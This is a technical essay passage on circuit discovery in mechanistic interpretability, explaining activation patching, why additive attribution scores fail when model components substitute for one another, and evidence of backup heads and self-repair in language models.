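# Additive attribution scores and components that substitute for one another in circuit discovery

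## Circuits, activation patching and the test case of indirect objects

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers pick one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for the small set of parts that produces it. A large language model has too many parts to test one by one, so the fast methods estimate a score for each part and keep those that score highest. Adding up these scores makes sense only if removing two parts together lowers the model's performance by about as much as the sum of the drops from removing each alone. This assumption sometimes fails because one part can take over when another is removed, and several newer methods exist largely to correct the resulting errors.

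### The transformer as a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

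*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how heads and MLPs communicate through a "residual stream". Each component adds its output to the stream, which at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Later components take that sum as their input. This makes the model a graph in which the components are nodes, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first feeds directly into the second. For example, a head in layer 2 has an edge to every head in layer 9 and another to the model's output. The head's direct effect is the part of its effect that travels along the edge to the output, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through later components.

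An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match, and the softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, so the queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. It writes the result back into the stream.

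Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The components' outputs add, but their effects on a logit need not, because some of the later steps are not linear. The softmax in attention and the MLPs' activation functions are nonlinear, and the divisor in layer normalisation depends on everything in the stream.

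A circuit is a subgraph of this graph: the nodes, or the nodes and edges, responsible for some behaviour.

### A sentence with two names

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs this task. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens library, uses the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject.

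The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. On this prompt it is 3.34, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.34} \approx 28$). Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of model components that make any person's name more likely to come next. Across the tutorial's eight prompts, the difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

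### Activation patching

To find out which components produce that difference, researchers swap activations between two runs of the model. One run uses a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs. The other uses a corrupted prompt, which otherwise matches the clean one but lacks the information the behaviour needs. For the sentence above, the tutorial changes the second "John" to "Mary". The correct answer becomes "John", and the logit difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John", falls to −3.20.

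Patching a head then takes three passes through the model. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and stores the head's activation, runs the clean prompt to get the baseline, and runs the clean prompt again with the stored activation written over the head's own. Everything downstream recomputes. If the logit difference drops from 3.34 to 2.34, the head's effect is 1. In general, for a component or set of components $S$ and an output measure $m$,

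$$E(S) = m(\text{clean run}) - m(\text{clean run with } S \text{ patched}),$$

averaged over many prompt pairs. A positive effect means that $S$ was helping.

Patching in this direction, from a corrupted run into a clean one, is called noising. In denoising, the experimenter patches clean values into a corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising tests whether a component is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient. They illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, like an AND gate, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising each component in turn finds both, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If C needs only one, like an OR gate, denoising finds both, but noising them one at a time misses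 both because the uncorrupted one still works. Two components that can substitute for each other form an OR gate.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which components an experiment can detect. Swapping the second name keeps the grammar and both candidate names, so the heads that register that a name comes next behave the same in both runs and show no effect. Wang and colleagues used a more drastic corruption, sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the repetition.

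Researchers can also remove a component without a matched prompt. Such removals are called ablations, and they differ in what takes the place of the activation:

- **Zero ablation** sets it to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may count on the usual average being there. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over some set of prompts. This deletes what varies between the prompts, such as which name a head is carrying, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it carries a name. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name sentences, template by template, to keep the grammar fixed.
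- **Resample ablation** uses the value from another prompt, and so amounts to noising. Its advantage is that the model only ever meets values it really produces.

### The price of testing everything

Each patch needs its own forward pass. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the number of passes grows quickly with finer parts and bigger models. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper on faster methods, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, with each neuron counted once at every token position. Averaging over prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes again. Researchers therefore estimate effects from gradients instead of measuring them.

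Testing sets of components would take still more runs. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. The term "exhaustive sweep" ordinarily refers to testing single components only.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the repeated name and outputs the remaining one. They assign 26 heads to seven roles in this procedure. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

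| Role | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second mention of the subject to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the token just after its first mention |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the repeat signal to the last token and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
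| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the opposite sign, lowering that name's logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Matter little in the intact model and supply the name once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the patched value reaches only chosen targets while the other heads stay frozen at their clean values. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. This identified the name movers, whose corruption sharply lowered the logit difference, and the negative name movers, whose corruption raised it. They then looked for heads that act on the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. In the same way,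 they found that the duplicate-token and induction heads are inputs to the S-inhibition heads, and that the previous-token heads are inputs to the induction heads.

Separate checks support the labels. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position. Additivity is sometimes a good description even inside this circuit, because when they scrambled or inverted these signals separately, a sum of two terms fit the measured logit differences with a mean error of 7% of the baseline.

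The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues report that the model can still do the task when they knock out any single MLP except the first, but fails when they knock out all the later MLPs together. This failure would have been hard to predict from the effects of knocking out each MLP separately.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit $C$ faithful if its average logit difference $F(C)$, measured while mean-ablating everything outside the circuit, is close to $F(M)$, the average logit difference of the full model $M$. Their circuit falls 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance.

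Faithfulness alone is a weak test, and their own toy example makes the weakness plain. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which suffices. An analyst who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit and half the mechanism. They therefore add a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage: for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

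$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out". Choosing $K = C_1$ exposes the analyst's mistake. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on with $C_2$.

Wang and colleagues could not check every subset of heads, so they tested a sample. When they knocked out random subsets, or all the heads with one role, from both the model and their 26-head circuit, the two still performed fairly similarly. They ran the same tests on a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. This circuit was about as faithful as the full one, but after the knockouts it did much worse than the model. A greedy search for the worst case also exposed failures in the full circuit. For some subsets, the gap between the model's and the circuit's logit differences reached 3.09, which is most of the intact model's logit difference.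 These subsets mixed heads from several roles in ways that nobody has explained.

A model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a token-copying task from five Pythia models, using a search that prunes edges by activation patching. Even repeated runs under the same conditions returned different subgraphs, but these worked interchangeably. The researchers suggest that redundant pathways make many edges individually dispensable, so which ones the search keeps depends on small accidental differences.

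### The MIB benchmark

Comparing discovery methods calls for common tasks and a common yardstick. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, supply both in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It scores a circuit by running it with everything outside it patched from a corrupted prompt, and expresses faithfulness as a ratio:

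$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component patched. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it matches the model.

Any method can look good at some convenient circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues take a series of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges that the circuit may keep, from 0.1% up to the whole. Plotting $f$ against $k$ gives a curve, which they summarise in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between it and the line at 1:

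$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better, but the two metrics score a circuit differently when it omits components that work against the right answer. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully patched model has one of −3. If a method leaves out the negative name movers and its circuit reaches 4.5, then $f = 7.5/6 = 1.25$. The surplus raises CPR but is an error of 0.25 under CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

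*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a competition built on the benchmark. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a random ranking of components had a CMD of 0.75, while the best entries had a CMD of 0.02. The highest CPR was 2.43, which is possible only because many of the circuits outscored the model they came from.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which proposes a rival scoring method, objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and bring $f$ below 1. The objection is fair for small circuits, where a negative head may be added before the heads it opposes. It is weaker for larger circuits, because a circuit meant to reproduce the model's behaviour should also contain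 the negative heads.

CPR and CMD both summarize faithfulness, and neither tests whether the circuit and the model still agree when they are damaged together. This gap matters more for substitution. In the toy model with two identical circuits, a method that ranks all of $C_1$ first and never finds $C_2$ would reach $f = 1$ once $C_1$ was included, and neither measure would penalize it for missing $C_2$.

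## What additive scores assume and why substitution breaks them

Keeping only the highest-scoring components relies on a claim about sets, because a researcher scores components one at a time but discards many at once. Kramár and colleagues state the claim as the "node additivity assumption": the effect of patching a set of components is approximately the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. For a set $S$,

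$$E(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} E(\{i\}).$$

Suppose we want a circuit of at most $k$ components, chosen so that patching everything else reduces performance as little as possible. If effects were exactly additive, the reduction would be the sum of the discarded components' effects. Keeping the $k$ components with the largest effects would minimise that sum, so ranking would be the best possible way to choose the circuit. Without additivity, the discarded components can each have zero effect when patched alone, even though patching them all together removes the behaviour entirely.

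Attribution patching estimates effects one component at a time, so it does not need to assume that effects add. Kramár and colleagues introduce that assumption for some rival methods that patch random sets of components. One of these methods estimates a component's effect as the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that do not. If effects add, the effects of the other components cancel out. If pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by $p$ times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others, where $p$ is the probability that a random set includes any given component.

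A gradient score can therefore give the wrong effect for a set of components for two reasons. The gradient can be a poor estimate of the effect of patching one component, which a better estimate or an exact patch will correct. The effect of patching several components together can also differ from the sum of their individual effects, even when those are exact. The examples in the rest of this discussion use exact effects, so none of their errors come from gradients.

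### Interactions

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, account for the gap between joint and single effects with the Möbius transform, a standard formula from combinatorics. It splits the effect of a set into one contribution from each of its subsets. The contribution of a set $T$ is its interaction,

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, E(R), \qquad E(\varnothing) = 0.$$

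For a single component this is just its effect. For two components it is

$$I(a,b) = E(a,b) - E(a) - E(b),$$

and for three it is

$$I(a,b,c) = E(a,b,c) - E(a,b) - E(a,c) - E(b,c) + E(a) + E(b) + E(c).$$

The interactions of all non-empty subsets of $S$ sum to $E(S)$, so effects are additive exactly when every interaction among two or more components is zero. Two components have one such interaction, three have four, and ten have 1,013.

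*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. It measured the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered this difference by 0.374, ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is $1.107 - 0.374 - 0.517 = 0.216$. An interaction between two components is the change in one's effect when the other is removed. Here, ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers the difference by 0.517 while the layer 1 MLP is in place and by 0.733 once it is gone.

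Testing every pair is not enough to establish additivity. Suppose three components are copies of one another and any one of them suffices. Removing one or two doesn't affect performance, but removing all three lowers it by 1. All three pairwise interactions are therefore zero, and the three-way interaction is 1. If the model instead needs any two of the three, each pair has an interaction of 1. The pairwise terms add up to 3, and a three-way interaction of −2 reduces the total to the true joint effect of 1.

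### Two kinds of backup

Two small examples isolate the problem. In both, $y$ is the output, and $a$ and $b$ are components that a researcher can patch.

**Example A (active backup).** The output is $y = a + b - ab$, with $a = b = 1$ on the clean prompt and $a = b = 0$ on the corrupted one. Either component alone produces the full output, $y = 1$.

**Example B (inactive backup).** The component $a$ normally passes on the information $u$ in the prompt, and the backup $b = u(1-a)$ does so only if $a$ has not. The output is $y = a + b$. On the clean prompt $u = a = 1$, and on the corrupted prompt $u = a = 0$, so $b = 0$ on both.

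The table gives the results of noising. In example B, $b$ recomputes when $a$ changes, unless the researcher patches $b$ as well.

| Patched | Example A: $a$, $b$, $y$ | Example B: $a$, $b$, $y$ | Effect in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Each single effect is 0, the joint effect is 1, and the interaction is +1. Substituting the rule for $b$ into example B gives $y = a + u - ua$, which is example A's formula with $u$ in place of $b$, so the examples are even more alike than they appear in the table. They differ in the backup's activation in the unpatched runs, which changes between the prompts in example A but is the same on both in example B.

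The distinction comes from the philosophy of causation, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, philosophers call this overdetermination, as in example A. The usual counterfactual test counts a throw as a cause only if the bottle would not have broken without it, so here it counts neither. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, this is preemption, as in example B. Mueller classifies the backup name movers in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption. For overdetermination, Mueller suggests a mechanism based on saturation, in which two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, so the second push adds almost nothing.

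According to Mueller, ablating single components in preemption finds the primary and misses only the backup. This is true only when the backup is imperfect. Let $b = r\,u(1-a)$, where $r$ is the share of the output that the backup restores. The effect of $a$ is $1-r$, the effect of $b$ is still 0, and the interaction is $r$. With $r = 0.7$, the primary gets a score of 0.3 although it carries the entire output in the intact model. With $r = 1$, as in example B, single ablations miss both components.

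Scores of exactly zero are an idealisation. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had found strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components have the same effect, each usually adds a measurable amount. But a score well above zero can still mislead, because researchers keep components that score above some threshold and treat the rest as irrelevant.

### Joint need and erasure

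The opposite of substitution occurs when two components are both needed. If $y = ab$ and the output is 1, removing either component reduces the output to 0, so each has an effect of 1. Removing both also has an effect of 1, but the individual scores add up to 2, so the interaction is −1.

Additivity can also fail when one component feeds another, even if every step is linear. If $b$ copies $a$ and the output copies $b$, patching either one removes the entire effect. Circuits contain many such chains. On the year task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions between the MLP in layer 0 and each of the next three MLPs, ranging from −0.286 to −0.391, as one would expect if the later MLPs use the output of the first.

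When two components are both needed for an output, their individual effects count that output twice. Both components then rank too high, but a researcher is likely to keep them anyway. When two components can substitute for each other, their scores are too low, and a researcher may discard both.

Erasure is easier to confuse with substitution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the output as $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ normally equals $u$. They look for functions $f$ for which removing $x$ has no effect on the output. One solution is erasure, $f = -x$, where a later component cancels whatever the earlier one wrote, so the output is always 0. Another is self-repair, where $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise, so the output is $u$ whether or not $x$ is removed. For values of 0 and 1, self-repair is the backup in example B.

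| Relation | Rule | $E(a)$ | $E(b)$ | $E(a,b)$ | $I(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $y = a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both needed | $y = ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chain | $b = a$, $y = b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Active backup (A) | $y = a + b - ab$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Inactive backup (B) | $b = u(1-a)$, $y = a + b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Erasure | $b = -a$, $y = a + b$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

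Erasure also has an interaction of +1, so a positive interaction is not enough to establish substitution. The later component's response doesn't distinguish the two either, because removing $a$ raises $b$ by exactly 1 in both cases, from −1 to 0 if $b$ is an eraser and from 0 to 1 if it is an inactive backup. Patching $b$ in the otherwise intact model does distinguish them, since removing an eraser raises the output and removing an inactive backup leaves it unchanged. Removing both components also distinguishes them, since this lowers the output by 1 under substitution and doesn't change it under erasure.

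### Why no pair of scores can fit

In either example A or B, no two additive scores $s_a$ and $s_b$ can predict the effect of patching every set of components. Patching $a$ or $b$ alone has no effect, so $s_a = 0$ and $s_b = 0$, but patching both has an effect of 1, which requires $s_a + s_b = 1$.

The best compromise in the least-squares sense minimises

$$s_a^2 + s_b^2 + (s_a + s_b - 1)^2,$$

and the solution is $s_a = s_b = \tfrac{1}{3}$. These scores predict an effect of 1/3 for each component alone, where the truth is 0, and 2/3 for the pair, where the truth is 1. They are wrong by 1/3 on every non-empty set. No other choice has a smaller worst error: if every prediction is within $e$ of the truth, each score is at most $e$ and their sum is at least $1 - e$, so $1 - e \le 2e$ and $e \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$. For any pair of components, the same argument gives a worst error of at least a third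 of the size of their interaction.

Measuring the scores more accurately would not remove this limit, because it comes from using one number per component to describe three effects that are not additive.

Researchers can still choose which effects the scores predict correctly. Scores of 0 and 0 are correct for removing either component alone, but wrongly predict that removing both has no effect. Scores of 1/2 and 1/2 are correct for the joint removal, but wrongly predict that removing one component halves the output. Scores of 1 and 0 are also correct for the joint removal, and in example B they identify the component that produces the output in the intact model, but they leave out the backup.

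Circuit discovery could select both components if each scored 1/3, because they would then rank above a useless component. But patching each component alone gives 0, so it does not produce these scores. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result using the formula of example A. They add an irrelevant component $n$, which also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula for the output. In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same single effect. Any score computed from these three quantities must therefore be the same for the backup $b$ and the irrelevant $n$. Only an experiment that also disturbs something else can distinguish them.

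Checking the scores with exact patches does not help either. Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to find promising components, then patching these individually to remove overestimates. In examples A and B, this check would confirm the zeros. They acknowledge that exact patching gives a component less weight when later components compensate for its loss, and that one could count the resulting omissions as false negatives that their evaluation does not capture.

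Mueller argues that missing a few components matters even in a search over billions of them, because the omissions are not random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, methods that overlook redundant components will repeatedly miss the same kinds of information. I find this convincing as a reason to measure redundancy, though we can't infer from it how much redundancy there is.

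### The choice of scale

Whether two components interact also depends on how the output is measured. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), a paper on information theory, gives an example in which the output is 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $\beta$ is large, the output is almost never 1 unless both inputs are, so both are needed on the probability scale. But the logit of that probability is $\beta(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, which is additive in the two inputs.

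Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 makes the inputs substitutes. With $\beta = 4$, the probability is 0.998 with both inputs, 0.881 with one and 0.119 with neither. The interaction is about 0.64 on the probability scale. On the logit scale, removing each input lowers the output by exactly 4, so the interaction is zero. An interaction value therefore means little unless the output measure is stated. Circuit studies often use the logit difference, but Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the right answer, which is not linear in the logits.

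No change of scale makes the effects additive in examples A and B. Removing either component alone leaves $y$ unchanged, so each single effect is zero on any scale. The joint effect is positive on any scale that keeps output 0 below output 1.

### Interaction inside a single patch

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that even an exact patch of a single component contains an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. The residual stream makes this hard to avoid. Patching a head changes what the head adds to the stream, but the stream still carries information from the original prompt around the head. Later layers combine the patched output with that information, often nonlinearly.

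Four runs separate the parts. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output of the clean run and $Y_{00}$ that of the corrupted run. Let $Y_{10}$ be the output of the clean run with the component's corrupted activation patched in, and $Y_{01}$ that of the corrupted run with its clean activation patched in. Then

$$\text{noising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{01} - Y_{00},$$

and the difference between them is the interaction term

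$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect (PIE), a term from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. "Indirect" here covers everything that passes through the patched component, including what it sends straight to the output. Their result is then

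$$\text{noising} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

A noising score therefore measures what the component contributes while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, which can differ greatly from what it contributes while the rest runs on the corrupted one. INT is positive when the clean context amplifies the component's contribution and negative when the clean context reduces it, for instance because something else already supplies the same information.

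| Component | Noising | Denoising (PIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ in example A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $a$ in example B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $b$ in example B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ or $b$ when both are needed | 1 | 0 | +1 |

INT and the subset interaction $I(a,b)$ have opposite signs. For substitutes, $I(a,b)$ is positive because removing one component makes the other more important, while INT is negative because the presence of one makes the other less important.

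Denoising finds both components of example A but misses components that are needed together, as with the OR and AND gates of Heimersheim and Nanda. Running both noising and denoising covers both cases but still misses the backup in example B. The backup's activation is 0 on both prompts, so patching it in either direction changes nothing.

Mueller proposes a broader test, which also injects high activations into inactive components. Setting $b = 1$ in the corrupted run of example B raises the output to 1 and reveals the backup. But $b$ doesn't take this value on either prompt, so a researcher has to guess it. The test would also pick out any component that can write the answer, even if the model never uses it as a backup.

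### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive how large INT can be. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that reaches the same point in the stream by other routes. Let $\Psi$ be the final output measure as a function of the stream at that point. The four runs correspond to the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Noising and denoising measure the change in $\Psi$ along two opposite sides, so INT depends on how much the slope of $\Psi$ varies from one side to the other. For a smooth $\Psi$, integrating this variation gives

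$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|,$$

where $P$ is the parallelogram, $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over $P$. In example A both changes have length 1 and the mixed second derivative of $a + b - ab$ is −1. This gives INT = −1, the largest size that the bound allows.

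The interaction, INT, is zero if the component does not change between the prompts, as with the backup in example B, or if nothing else changes. It is also zero if the contributions of the component and its surroundings add in $\Psi$, as they always do when $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant). Otherwise, INT tends to be small when the prompts produce similar activations. For six heads in the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value.

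They then compared how noising and denoising rank attention heads, using exact patches throughout. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when that prompt used three unrelated names. It was 0.603 for a gender-bias task and 0.513 for the year task. The correlation was much lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

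Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this pattern to how similar the paired prompts are in meaning. Counting changed words would not predict it, since the year task changes only two digits. The correlations also need careful interpretation because they cover every head, including the many with effects close to zero, whose order hardly matters. On IOI, though, the disagreement extends to heads near the top of the rankings.

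Interaction is rarest in artificial models. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the model's true circuit. The compiled model stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, INT was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. A discovery method can therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained ones.

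### From single patches to sets

For a set of components $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the two kinds of interaction in one formula:

$$E(C) = \sum_{i \in C} \text{PIE}(i) + \sum_{i \in C} \text{INT}(i) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T).$$

The first two sums together give the single noising effects, and the third contains the subset interactions. The three sums are 2, −2 and 1 in example A, and 1, −1 and 1 in example B. In both examples they add up to the true joint effect of 1, and an additive score leaves out the third sum.

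The interaction between two components can be nonzero even when INT is zero. In example B, the backup has an INT of 0 but an interaction of +1 with the primary. In the linear chain, both components have an INT of 0, and their interaction is −1. So even when noising and denoising closely agree, the effects of several components may not be additive.

The same formula applies to faithfulness, because testing a circuit means patching everything outside it as a set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit, using prompts with three unrelated names as the source of corrupted values. Patching the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, whereas additive effects would have lowered it by 6.19. Patching all the heads thus had a smaller effect than patching the circuit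 alone, and this was also true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Patching the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference when the circuit is intact but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit is already patched, so a single score for these heads would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

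## Evidence that language models contain substitutes

Examples A and B are invented, so how much their lesson matters depends on how often trained models behave like them. Researchers have found many cases of self-repair, in which a model's output partly recovers after they remove a component. The recovery can come from a substitute, from weaker erasure by later components, or from layer normalisation magnifying what is left in the residual stream. All three lower the removed component's score, but only a substitute can itself have a score near zero, so it matters for circuit discovery how much of the recovery each one explains.

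### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the first case in the IOI circuit. They knocked out the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and looked for other heads that then wrote the correct name directly to the output. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues recount, eight heads had a direct effect above a 2% threshold, and only four of these behaved much like name movers.

The threshold applied to a head's contribution after the knockout, regardless of how much that contribution had grown. This matters for 9.0 and 9.7, whose activations are identical before and after the knockout. The name movers' output cannot reach either head, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and 10.0 comes a layer later. The two heads may still matter more once the name movers are gone, as in example A, but unlike the backup in example B, they cannot switch on in response.

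The knockout also made the negative name movers lower the correct name's logit less than before. The output therefore recovered in two ways at once, and researchers have since mostly tried to separate them.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed whole attention or MLP layers one at a time.

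They measured each layer's importance in two ways. To get its direct effect, they multiplied its output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, holding the final normalisation fixed. To get its total effect, they ablated the layer, using activations from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

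To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the logit of the model's preferred token much more than it had in the intact model. The direct effects of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

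The later MLPs also changed. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the preferred token, and they lowered it less after an attention layer promoting that token was removed, which is a partial form of erasure.

Across prompts, the later layers' combined response grew roughly in proportion to the ablated layer's direct effect. In the middle of the network, this response made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

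Both figures include the weaker erasure by MLPs, so they do not measure substitution alone. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs. Attention layers provided more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier, so substitution is a more likely explanation there. However, ablating a whole layer cannot show which head replaced which. The measurements also cover only what a layer writes directly to the logits. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the compensating layers also supply the intermediate information that the ablated layer would have passed on.

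### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They ablated the heads of several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

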